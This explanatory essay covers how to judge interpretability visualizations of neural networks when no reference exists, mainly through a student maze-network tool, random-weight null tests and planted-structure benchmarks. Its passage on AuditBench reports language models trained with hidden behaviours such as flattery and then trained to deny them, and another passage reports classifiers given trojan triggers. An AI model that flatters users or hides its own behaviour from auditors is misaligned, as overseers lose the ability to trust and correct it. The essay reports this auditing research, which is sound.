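# Judging exploratory visualizations of neural networks when there is no reference to compare them with

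## What is an interpretability visualization, and why is its success hard to judge?

An interpretability visualization is a picture of what happens inside a neural network, drawn to help researchers understand how the network produces its outputs. Training, not a programmer, sets the network's rules. It adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the outputs are good, and the resulting long calculation comes with no explanation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer such calculations, draw pictures because people notice patterns in an image that they would miss in a table. People also see patterns that aren't there, so even a clear picture needs checking, which is difficult when nobody has drawn the same thing before.

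A good small example is ndisp, a student project that Tristan Trim built at the University of Victoria in Canada. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) describes its first version. The network under study steers a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. Earlier researchers had trained it with the cheese always near the top-right corner, and it sometimes heads for that corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues had already studied this network closely in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023).

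### Activations, and how ndisp colours them

The maze reaches the network as a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and passes through a sequence of layers. Fifteen of these are convolutional, meaning that each applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image. A unit is any component whose output a researcher can read, such as a single neuron or one of these detectors (a channel). A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) pictures a layer's activations as a cube, with two dimensions for the position in the image and the third for the channels.

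The maze network's first layer has 64 channels, so each position has 64 values. These values are the coordinates of a point in the layer's 64-dimensional activation space. If the points for two positions are close together, the later layers receive almost the same information about both positions.

People usually view such a layer by printing each channel as its own image, which gives 64 images for the first layer. Trim compares this to having all the carved blocks for a block print, each of which adds one colour, but never seeing the finished print. To produce something like that print, Trim first uses a clustering algorithm to group positions whose points lie near one another in activation space. PixCol, the colouring tool, then highlights a whole group when the user hovers over any member of it, and the user picks a colour and types a label. A second tool, NDSP (n-dimensional scatter plot),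 displays the same points as a cloud that the user can turn to check whether a group is really one clump. The user can also move points that the algorithm has put in the wrong group. Ordinary handles for turning the cloud became useless well above ten dimensions, so Trim let the user select some points and turn the cloud by their centre.

Trim later became unhappy with sharp groups and wrote two tools that do without them. In rgb-projection, the user picks positions that define a line through activation space, and where each other position falls along that line determines how red it becomes. Two more lines do the same for green and blue. The hyperbrush is a paintbrush that spreads colour through activation space instead of across the canvas, so one dab colours all the positions with similar activations, wherever they are in the maze. Rgb-projection is based on the assumption that directions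 in activation space carry the meaning, and the hyperbrush on the assumption that locations do, but Trim does not know which is right.

In the first layer, the colours separated the mouse, the cheese, the straight paths and the corners, and Trim and Grayston write that they were "very impressed". About halfway through the network, the results were worse. Hierarchical clustering, which joins the nearest points step by step, put some positions in one group and left each of the others in a group of its own. K-means, which divides the points among a preset number of centres, gave a different picture, and sorting by hand gave another.

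Trim considers the preliminary results too subjective to strongly support any specific conclusion, though they may point to promising directions. Trim also says the clearer images might come from a better technique or from wishful thinking. One thing that Mini and colleagues had found in the same network never showed up in the colours. In an earlier class project, Trim and two fellow students tested a stand-alone scatter plot on untrained users, before and after small changes to the interface. The students thought the users could pick out patterns, even though few realised they were turning a ten-dimensional object. The university's liability policy barred the group from keeping any data from the trials, so the students' impression is the only evidence from them.

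### Other kinds of picture

The simplest visualizations are exemplars, which are real inputs from a dataset that strongly activate a chosen unit. A feature visualization serves the same purpose with a synthetic image, which a computer adjusts until it strongly activates the unit. A heatmap, or saliency map, shades the parts of one particular input that contributed most to an output. A circuit graph shows the few components that together carry out some behaviour, with arrows showing how one influences another.

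A projection lays out many points of activation space on a flat map. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares this to seeing the forest, and looking at single units to seeing one tree at a time. But some projection methods hide whatever is perpendicular to the chosen view, and others mix real structure with artefacts of the layout, according to *Say 👋 to dtour*, the announcement of a tool for moving between projections.

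Dashboards collect several displays on one page. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), for instance, shows the inputs on which a feature is most active and highlights the activation at each token (each piece of the text that encodes the maze). Such dashboards usually show features rather than single units because, as Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues note, one unit may respond to things as unrelated as cats and cars. To find these features, many researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active parts. Each part corresponds to a direction in activation space, called an SAE feature.

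### Intelligible, faithful, useful

Someone who calls an interpretability visualization good could mean that it is intelligible, faithful or useful. It is intelligible if people can say what it shows and they agree. It is faithful if what it suggests about the network is true. It is useful if people do some stated task better with it than without it. People can easily show only that a visualization is intelligible, then discuss it as though they had also shown that it is faithful and useful.

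*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) discusses a unit that is activated most by photographs of baseballs. People shown these photographs would probably all say that the unit detects baseballs. But the synthetic image for the same unit suggests that it detects stripes, which the seams of a baseball presumably happen to supply. If that is right, the photographs are very easy to understand, but they suggest something false and are not much use. Someone who relied on them to predict whether the unit would react to a striped shirt would guess wrong, and someone who switched the unit off to stop the network from recognising baseballs might cause other changes they didn't expect.

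A visualization can also have some of these properties without the others. The layer halfway through the maze network has 128 channels on a 16 by 16 grid, or 32,768 activations for a single maze. A printout of them all would be perfectly faithful but unreadable. ndisp's first layer may well be both readable and true, but Trim and Grayston remark that nearly all the concepts in it would be easy to program by hand, and it isn't obvious what knowing that a first layer detects edges would help anyone do better.

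A faithful visualization needs more than accurate numbers. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues expect that people who use a trustworthy interface will not come to hold wrong beliefs about the model, and they admit that their own interfaces could do better at this. They also chose to demonstrate their interfaces on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, because its neurons seem unusually meaningful. This makes GoogLeNet a sensible model for developing a tool, but testing the tool on it is a poor way to learn how often the tool misleads people.

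### Exploring and confirming

Exploratory work generates hypotheses, while confirmatory work tests a hypothesis fixed beforehand. Mini and colleagues did both on the maze network. They looked over the 128 channels and judged by eye that eleven were active where the cheese was. The claim would have rested on visual inspection alone if they had stopped there, but they also worked out what should happen when the activations of those eleven channels are replaced with activations from a different maze. If the channels carry the position of the cheese, the swap should alter the mouse's behaviour when the cheese is somewhere else in the other maze, and should do little when it is in the same place.

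They ran this test on 200 mazes and looked at the square where the mouse has to choose between the cheese and the corner. The swap changed the most probable move in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they matched. The gap is decent evidence for the hypothesis, and the test could easily have contradicted it. But if the channels carried only the cheese's position, the 11% should have been close to zero. Moving the cheese itself also steered the mouse more strongly than editing the channels did, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too, which visual inspection had missed.

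Exploration is still valuable because it supplies the hypotheses to test. The problem arises when researchers explore and then report their findings as if they had confirmed them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how researchers usually use heatmaps to study agents that learn by trial and error. They look at the maps for one agent in a handful of situations and interpret its strategy from them. The paper counts only two studies that had moved towards systematic measurement.

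Papers can rely just as heavily on flat maps. *Hierarchical Learning for Maze Navigation* (2025) presents a projection of another maze network's activations as the "clearest qualitative evidence" that its internal space has the structure of the maze. Squares that are close in the maze are often close on the map. But a graph network like this one mixes each square's information with its neighbours' by design, so some of the closeness could appear regardless of what the network learned.

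### Nothing to score against

A researcher can grade an image classifier by comparing its answers with the correct labels, but pictures of a network's insides have no such labels. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) explains that this is because the true working mechanism of a model that learned from natural data is rarely available, and finding it is arguably the whole purpose of interpretability methods.

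Comparing methods doesn't settle which is right, because they can disagree. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that a single prediction can have many competing and even contradictory explanations. ndisp's three pictures of one layer pose a similar problem. Each correctly renders some way of grouping the points, but nobody knows which grouping, if any, matches what the network computes.

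So the author's sense of clarity becomes the measure, often without anyone deciding that it should. Trim and Grayston call hierarchical clustering "very accurate" at shallow layers because the groups meant something to them. This standard can also affect the result. In their coloured first layer, each type of corner came in four groups, except for one type at the bottom left. Trim and Grayston took the exception for an error, found two clumps in the scatter plot that the algorithm had merged, split them by hand, and treated the completed pattern as confirmation that the split was right. The edit may be correct, since the clumps did look separate. But they then report, as an impressive regularity, that every type of corner has exactly four groups. They don't describe a similar search for errors among the corners that already fitted, and they might have split a group in the same way if a type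 really had only three.

ndisp is not unusual in this. Davis (2025), in *Visualizing Interpretability*, designed a dashboard prototype after one interview and a survey whose published chart shows two responses, and left testing with users for later. For a first prototype that is a normal order of work. It does mean that the design has so far met no judge except its designer and, at most, three other people.

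### Two early attempts at a standard

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that evaluation in the field largely came down to "you'll know it when you see it". They did not think this worthless, because a human's first impression is a reasonable first test, but it cannot tell anyone which of two methods is better or whether a method will carry over to a new problem. They proposed three levels of evaluation:

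- Real people do a real task. Doctors make diagnoses with the explanation, say, and the researcher counts the errors they catch. The comparison to beat is how much an explanation from another human helps.
- Real people do a simplified task. They choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from the explanation and an input, or say what would have to change in the input to change the output.
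- No people take part, and a formal measure such as sparsity stands in for quality.

The evaluations on that list get much less expensive from top to bottom, and researchers have tended to choose the less expensive ones. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, found that researchers in that field rarely evaluate on real tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim allow formal measures, the least expensive level, for immature methods, but consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the general class of method. For a new kind of visualization, those experiments do not exist yet.

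Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, instead distinguish three properties of an explanation. Generalizability is how well the knowledge in an explanation holds up on new data. Fidelity is how faithfully the explanation reflects the system. One common test is to mask the parts of an input that the explanation marks as important and measure how much the prediction changes. Persuasibility is how well people understand the explanation and respond to it. This definition combines usefulness with comprehensibility and satisfaction, which is unfortunate because a pleasing picture can easily be useless.

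Yang and colleagues do warn against relying on satisfaction alone. They cite an experiment in which people's satisfaction with explanations depended largely on how long they took to respond and had no clear relation to how accurately they answered. They also doubt that one reference could serve everybody, because an engineer checking a self-driving car may want a detailed explanation while the driver wants a short one. They concede that if explanations are scored by how readily people understand them, a true explanation that conflicts with those people's beliefs will score poorly. This is a direct problem for exploratory work, and Yang and colleagues knew of no technique that could properly distinguish such an explanation from noise.

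## What can replace a missing reference visualization?

A reference visualization shows the same object as the new one, and researchers already accept it as sound. With enough reference visualizations, researchers can measure how often a new method misses structure that is there and how often it shows structure that isn't. They can't measure either error rate from the new visualization alone, because both require knowing from another source what the network contains.

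A method can easily improve one rate while worsening the other. If a user tells a clustering tool to split the 256 positions in a layer of the maze network into 200 groups, the cheese will almost certainly get its own group, but so will many positions that the network treats alike. References therefore have to include cases where researchers know the structure is absent. Null visualizations, which come from systems known to lack the structure, can supply some of these cases.

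A baseline visualization is a simple, easily made picture that a new method should outperform. Unlike a reference, it doesn't have to be right. For ndisp, the obvious baseline is the usual printout of one grey image per channel. If people found the corners of a maze faster with ndisp than with 64 grey images, ndisp would have outperformed its baseline, but both could still mislead them about what the network does with corners. In experiments with people, natural exemplars often serve as the baseline.

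The phrase "reference images" has yet another meaning in some experiments. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) showed people the output of various tools and asked them to choose, from eight options, the feature each tool was meant to reveal. When the options were images, the paper calls them reference images. Seven of the eight were wrong answers, and none showed the inside of a network.

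Nobody had drawn the maze network the way ndisp draws it, so Trim had no proper reference. A researcher in that position can still check whether the tool shows something others have already established, whether different methods or models agree, or whether the tool finds structure that someone deliberately built in.

### Rediscovering a known finding

ndisp has already had one test of this kind, and it failed. In the layer where Mini and colleagues found their eleven cheese-tracking channels, the high activations of channel 55 move across the 16 by 16 grid as the cheese moves across the maze. Trim coloured the same layer with the hyperbrush, and the cheese did not appear. Trim calls this a clear discrepancy and thinks the tools are probably deficient, but also suggests that the position of the cheese in that particular maze may be to blame.

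The tools could well miss the cheese. The hyperbrush and the clustering algorithms compare positions by their distance in activation space, and all 128 channels contribute to that distance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two ordinary positions differ by 0.5 in each of the 117 channels that don't track the cheese. The distance between them is then the square root of 117 × 0.25, or about 5.4. If the cheese adds a difference of 1 in each of the other eleven channels, the distance grows only to about 6.3. The cheese would barely stand out, even though the network uses it to steer. Rgb-projection would show the cheese only if the user happened to pick a line that runs roughly in the direction in which the cheese changes the activations.

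The choice of maze could also be the problem, because the mouse doesn't always seek the cheese. When Mini and colleagues swapped in cheese activations from a maze where the cheese lay far from its usual corner, the mouse ignored it. The strength of the signal might vary between mazes, and Trim examined too few to tell. The choice of layer is a less likely explanation, since both projects looked at the same one.

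Alternatively, the earlier finding might be overstated. Trim has wondered whether the network stores the position of the cheese at all, but the swap experiment is evidence that it does.

Mini and colleagues also set a single activation in channel 55 to a large positive value, and the mouse often headed for the corresponding part of the maze. That would be hard to explain if the channel had nothing to do with the cheese. The eleven channels' share of the cheese signal could be overstated, however.

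To separate these explanations, a researcher can make two versions of each of a few dozen mazes, identical except for the position of the cheese. The researcher first prints channel 55 for both versions, which doesn't require ndisp. If the high activations don't follow the cheese, the tool isn't at fault, and either the earlier finding fails in these mazes or the researcher has loaded the wrong layer. If the activations do follow the cheese, the researcher colours both versions with ndisp, using the same settings. The tool's first failure was bad luck if it now shows the move in most pairs, but if it shows the move in none, it can't display this kind of change.

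How much a single hit or miss should count depends on how often sound and unsound tools show a known structure. If a sound tool shows it 90% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time, a hit is three times as likely from a sound tool (0.9 / 0.3), so it triples the odds that the tool is sound. A miss is seven times as likely from an unsound tool (0.7 / 0.1), so it divides those odds by seven. Someone who started at even odds would put the probability that the tool is sound at 75% after a hit and 12.5% after a miss.

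These rates are made up, and the answer changes a lot with them:

| Situation | Sound tool shows it | Unsound tool shows it | A hit multiplies the odds by | A miss divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90% | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| The structure is faint in many inputs | 60% | 30% | 2 | 1.75 |
| The user knows the answer and can adjust the picture | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 2 |
| The earlier finding has a 20% chance of being false | 73% | 30% | 2.4 | 2.6 |

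(The last row assumes that a sound tool shows an absent structure 5% of the time, which gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 5% = 73%.)

ndisp's miss probably belongs nearer the second row than the first, so it is a reason to run the paired mazes and not yet a reason to abandon the tool. The third row is the one to worry about if a later version succeeds. An ndisp user makes so many choices by hand that someone who knows where the cheese is could almost always give it a colour of its own. A hit would mean much more if a colleague hid the mazes and Trim had to locate the cheese from the activations alone.

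Rediscovering a known finding, even without being told about it, doesn't measure how often a tool shows patterns that aren't there. Known findings are also, by definition, ones that existing methods could detect. A tool like ndisp could therefore miss patterns visible in channel-by-channel printouts and still reveal others that the printouts don't show, though its author would need other evidence that it does.

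### Agreement between methods or models

A picture that several methods agree on is one possible substitute for the missing reference. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a procedure in *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*. They assembled a "committee" of more than 80 image classifiers and used one explanation algorithm to make a heatmap for each classifier on the same image. They then rescaled the heatmaps, averaged them into a consensus, and scored each classifier by how closely its heatmap resembled that consensus.

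Li and colleagues ran the procedure with two algorithms. LIME fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour around one image and scores each patch of the image. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times and averages how sensitive the output is to each pixel. On photographs of birds in which people had marked the bird's pixels, the consensus matched the marked area better than any single classifier's heatmap. Classifiers whose heatmaps were closer to the consensus also tended to be more accurate, with correlations of about 0.8 on general photographs and 0.9 on birds. The choice of committee made little difference, since scoring the same 16 classifiers with 20 different committees gave scores that had an average correlation of 0.96 with the original ones.

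This is good evidence that averaging removes the quirks of individual heatmaps, but averaging can't remove an error that all the heatmaps share. Within each run, the whole committee used the same explanation algorithm, which Li and colleagues assumed was trustworthy. The classifiers were also trained on the same photographs, so they may have picked up the same flaws. In that case, the consensus could accurately show what these classifiers do, but it would be a poor guide to a classifier trained differently.

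The match with the birds is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the marked pixels show where the bird is, not which pixels the classifiers used. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, point to a classifier that reported a herd of sheep in a picture of an empty green hillside. If the committee recognised a forest bird partly by the leaves around it, a faithful heatmap should colour the leaves and would match the bird less well. An algorithm that favoured large objects in the middle of the image might match it better. Arras and colleagues note that always pointing to the centre works well on one common test of heatmaps.

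Using two algorithms helps, since LIME and SmoothGrad work quite differently and gave similar scores to the classifiers. But both score each part of the image separately, so neither can show that two parts matter only in combination. Arras and colleagues also discuss an earlier result suggesting that several methods that work backwards from the output through the layers produce much the same heatmap whatever the later layers contain. These methods would then agree because they all leave out the same part of the network. Arras and colleagues did not see this harm the heatmaps for their own twelve-layer network, and suspect it matters mainly in much deeper ones.

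Agreement between methods is therefore more informative when their errors have different causes. If two methods each show a certain false pattern 30% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will show it only 9% of the time, but if they show it for the same reason, both will show it 30% of the time. Hierarchical clustering, k-means and the hyperbrush all rely on distances in activation space, so agreement among them would add little if distance is a bad guide to what the later layers use. Agreement between a colouring and a swap experiment would add much more, because the swap relies on neither distances nor a person's ability to spot patterns.

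Disagreement is harder to use, because a broken heatmap and a classifier with an unusual but real strategy both get low scores from the committee. Researchers doing exploratory work hope to find things that other methods have missed, so scoring by resemblance to the majority would give their best discoveries low scores.

### Planting structure in images and networks

Researchers can avoid both problems by building the structure themselves. Arras and colleagues did this with computer-rendered scenes, each with three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. The network had to answer questions such as what material a tiny cyan sphere is made of. Because a program generated both the scenes and the questions, the researchers knew exactly which pixels belonged to the object being asked about. Their dataset has 10,000 images, 39,761 simple questions about a single object, and 100,000 complex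 questions that can involve several objects.

They trained a network that answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, then applied ten explanation methods to its correct answers. Their main measure, relevance mass accuracy, is the share of a heatmap's total intensity that falls on the right object. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution, had the highest average, 0.85. Grad-CAM, which combines the channels of the last convolutional layer and enlarges the result to fit the image, had the lowest, 0.09.

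The gap is large, but some of it comes from the test, because Grad-CAM's heatmaps are coarse and many of the objects were small. Arras and colleagues also used a second measure. For an object that covers n pixels, it takes the n most intense pixels in the heatmap and calculates the fraction that lie on the object. On this measure, Grad-CAM scored 0.17 overall but 0.55 on large objects, the same as the plain gradient method. Someone who wanted to explain a network's answers about large objects might reasonably rank the methods differently.

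The scores also overstate how well the methods would perform without known answers, because Arras and colleagues used those answers to choose the best settings for each method. Integrated gradients, for example, compares the image with an uninformative starting image. It scored 0.71 with a grey starting image but only 0.27 with the black one that its inventors had used. A researcher without known answers could not have known which to choose.

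Arras and colleagues found almost the reverse of what was suggested by earlier tests with randomized networks, which Grad-CAM had passed and guided backpropagation had failed. They trust their own result more because their test leaves the network unaltered. However, they knew which object each question was about, which isn't quite the same as knowing which pixels the network used. To check their assumption that the network used the object's own pixels, they looked at questions about colour, which can only be answered from the object itself. The scores of the three best methods changed by at most 0.02. This makes the assumption plausible, although they concede that a network could use an object's shadow to judge its shape.

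Casper and colleagues put the structure in the network instead. They altered a small part of an image classifier's training data so that the classifier learned twelve "trojans", each linking a trigger to a wrong answer. Pasting a smiley emoji anywhere in a photograph made the network answer "bullfrog" on 95.8% of test images. Other triggers changed the style of the whole image, for example to look like jellybeans or wood grain, and some were ordinary objects such as forks. The researchers could measure how often a trigger worked, so they knew that the network had learned the link.

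They first tested 16 heatmap methods on an easy version of the problem, using images that already contained a pasted trigger, and measured how well each heatmap matched the trigger's location. The baseline was an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Five methods modestly beat it on average, and only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, beat it consistently.

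The harder test used nine methods that synthesize images from scratch. Casper and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100, with one group for each method and one that saw the output of all nine. Guessing among the eight options would be right 12.5% of the time. With any single method, people chose the right answer no more than half the time overall, and no method worked in general for the style triggers. The group that saw all nine did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

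Casper and colleagues made a separate feature visualization for each of ten internal units that strongly promoted the wrong answer. These helped people less than visualizing the output for that answer directly, which is the most discouraging result for anyone exploring a network unit by unit. The researchers think that several units together usually represent a trigger, and that pictures of single units add a lot that has nothing to do with it.

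The test also gave participants two advantages that a researcher studying an unfamiliar network lacks. Every tool was aimed at the one class, out of 1,000, that the trigger made the network wrongly predict, and the participants chose from a list of options that included the trigger.

### Planted benchmarks from 2026

Newer benchmarks plant far more structure. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations, without a network, for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to decompose. The standard version has 16,384 planted features, each a known direction in activation space. To imitate real language models, some features can occur only when a broader "parent" feature does, and some are much more common than others. A researcher trains an SAE on the activations and then checks how closely its learned directions match the planted ones.

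An SAE can reproduce activations well, which is the usual measure of performance, and still learn directions that match the true ones poorly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes results for four types of SAE on this benchmark. One type, BatchTopK, reproduced 89% of the variation in the activations, but the average similarity between the true directions and the nearest learned ones was only 0.49, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Another type, TopK, reproduced 95% and reached a similarity of 0.83. If the same holds in language models, a dashboard could display features that the model doesn't have, even if its SAE reproduces activations very well.

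Researchers can also use planted features to test quality scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the artificial activations, added three deliberately damaged ones and one that was perfect by construction, and checked whether popular quality scores rose with true quality. One score, which measures how well an SAE lets researchers remove an unwanted association from a classifier, tended to fall as true quality rose at some settings. Chanin also points out that a score can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing, which is also a problem for Li and colleagues' stable consensus.

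This check did not cover two of the scores. In one, a language model writes a label for a feature and a second model uses the label to predict when the feature will be active. Of the scores in the set, this one comes closest to measuring whether a feature is intelligible, but it can't be checked with randomly chosen directions because they have no meaning for a label to describe. Casper and colleagues used a smiley emoji as a trigger, which does have a meaning and which people can recognise in a picture, but they planted only twelve triggers. So far, the benchmarks with thousands of known features can test whether a method is faithful but not whether people understand what it shows.

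### Does success on planted structure carry over?

Finding planted structure shows that a tool can find something, but the result may not apply to the structures that ordinary training produces if they are too different. Casper and colleagues raise this concern about their own work. Networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so finding one may be much easier than finding a real fault.

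If so, failure should count for more than success, because there is little reason to trust a tool to reveal faint associations if it can't reveal a strong one. But a tool may also fail because of the survey or because the planted structure is unusual. Casper and colleagues are unsure how strongly failure on their benchmark should count against a tool.

How researchers plant a structure can also determine which tools look good. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations demonstrating it, and half from invented documents describing it. Further training, in a milder and a stronger form, taught them not to admit to it. An AI agent then used various tools to help it question each model and made ten guesses at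 the behaviour.

Tools that read or edit activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against admissions. On models that had learned from conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. Whether these tools look helpful in a benchmark can therefore depend on how its models were trained. It isn't obvious which kind of model is closer to one that has picked up a bad habit in ordinary training, and a tool that helps with planted behaviours in both kinds may not help with natural ones.

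Planted structure also reflects its designers' ideas about what networks contain. In SynthSAEBench every feature is a direction, so the central assumption behind SAEs is true by construction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer some evidence that their artificial data resembles real models in other ways. SAEs trained on it show several problems known from language models, including good reconstruction alongside poor features. But two systems can share some failures and still differ in the structure that matters. Because the benchmark's features are all directions, it would favour rgb-projection over the hyperbrush whatever is true of the maze network, so it couldn't settle Trim's uncertainty about whether directions or locations carry the meaning.

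ndisp can be tested on a case partway between planted and learned structure. Channel 55 comes from ordinary training, but a researcher can set its activation at any position in the maze. Trim could raise one activation in small steps and record the value at which the mouse changes course and the value at which the colours visibly change. If the mouse changes course at a much lower value than the colours, ndisp fails to show something that the network acts on. If the colours change first, ndisp is at least sensitive enough to show this signal, and the missing cheese needs another explanation.

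## Would an untrained network produce the same picture?

If a pattern also appears in pictures of an untrained network, it isn't evidence of anything the trained network learned. To test for this, a researcher repeats the whole procedure on a network with the same architecture but random weights and checks whether the result still seems meaningful. This null visualization shows how much of the picture comes from the drawing method, the input and the architecture alone.

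ndisp's first layer badly needs such a test. A convolutional layer applies the same detectors everywhere, so two positions with identical surroundings get identical activations whatever the weights are. With 64 random detectors, positions with different surroundings would almost always get different activations. The colours could therefore separate the mouse, the cheese, the paths and the corners in a network that had learned nothing. Trim and Grayston's four groups for each type of corner might just be four positions around the corner, which an untrained layer would also tell apart. Training can change the distances between points, and therefore the groups, so the outcome isn't certain. But until someone runs the test, the clear colours say very little about training.

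### Heatmaps that survive random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran this test on heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the heatmaps at each step. For Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs, this took 17 steps.

Guided backpropagation, which traces the output back through the layers and drops negative contributions, drew nearly the same heatmap even after the network's weights were replaced with random values. A method that doesn't react to that change can't help anyone debug a network. The plain gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, did change, and so did Grad-CAM.

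Integrated gradients was harder to judge. The outline of a bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of layers, so by eye the method seemed to fail the test. But a heatmap also shows whether each pixel counts for or against the answer. When they included this in the comparison, the correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The outline remained because the method multiplies a measure of sensitivity by the pixel values, so the photograph stays visible in the heatmap whatever the network does.

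In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks on them until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, and the researchers thought an analyst could easily mistake some of the other heatmaps for legitimate ones.

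Some of the heatmaps also looked a lot like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues worked out why this happens in a small network with one random 3 by 3 pixel filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby filter outputs are positive. Across a uniform patch, either all of these outputs are positive or none are, but this pattern changes at an edge, so the heatmap traces edges without any training.

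*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the random-weights test depend on the images. The researchers made images containing several objects and trained different networks to name different ones. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images. It highlighted the object each network had learned to name, and its heatmaps looked different from those of a random network.

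A photograph with a single object may be a poor test because both heatmaps can highlight the object, the untrained network's because the edges are there and the trained network's because the object is the answer. A null test needs inputs for which the trained and untrained networks should produce different pictures. For the maze network, a researcher could add a coloured square that has never been related to the reward. If ndisp highlights the square as clearly as the cheese, ndisp's colours probably show what is visible in the maze rather than what matters to the mouse.

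### Features from untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a model with random weights that matched the mean and variance of the trained ones
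- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens as they enter and leave the network)
- the model as it was before the first step of training
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on 100 million tokens for each layer they studied and sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger language model, labelled each feature. It then had to use the label to distinguish passages with the feature's active tokens marked from passages with other tokens marked.

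The labels for the random networks often worked about as well as those for the trained ones, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between random and trained networks was larger in the smallest models and narrowed as the models grew. A dashboard of well-labelled features could therefore come from an untrained network.

The labels may have worked so well because some of the sampled features detected a single token, which makes a feature very easy to label. One feature from an untrained model was active on the word "trainers", both for coaches at a tennis club and for running shoes. Another was active on "papers", for both academic papers and abrasive papers. A feature from a network with random weights was active on "Christian", in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders". A token enters the network as the same vector each time, so even random layers respond to it consistently.

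Heap and colleagues found the difference they were looking for with another measure, how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, but in the random ones it usually stayed low. Some features of the trained model were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels, whereas in the random networks a wider spread generally went with worse labels. The average label score did not show this difference, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They also cite an earlier study of chess, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

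Another test keeps the trained network and randomizes the tool. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* did this with SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, another language model, by restricting part of each SAE to random values. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for the quality of their labels, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting known concepts with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at using features to edit the model's knowledge.

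Not all of these baselines are completely random. One lets each direction move during training as long as its similarity to its random starting point stays at 0.8 or more. This leaves a fair amount of room for learning, because a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to its starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1).

The equivalent for ndisp is to colour the trained network with randomly chosen lines in rgb-projection. If people find those pictures as clear as the ones Trim made with carefully chosen lines, choosing carefully had no benefit they could see.

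### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed related to the photographs, because the neuroscientists had not corrected for the number of places they tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar problem with neural networks, citing studies in which heatmaps, probes, SAEs, circuit graphs and even causal methods produced plausible explanations of random networks.

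The paper's demonstration uses BERT, an older language model, with all its weights randomized. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. They drew a grid of layers and principal components (the main directions in which the activations vary) and coloured every cell whose correlation with positive or negative sentiment had a p-value below 0.05. Some cells were coloured, although the network had never learned anything about language or sentiment. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they expect that doing so would remove these correlations.

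They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the sentiment from the activations. It did better than guessing, and in this case the activations did contain information about the sentiment. A word like "awful" sends the same signal into the random layers every time, so the probe can learn which sentiment that signal implies. But the probe learned that link from its own training, and the network only responded consistently to the word.

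The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail, all of which could affect ndisp:

- **Estimation error.** The result changes with the sample of inputs, the random seed or the settings. A colouring that works for one maze may not work for another.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly. This would happen if the network doesn't sort positions into groups at all.
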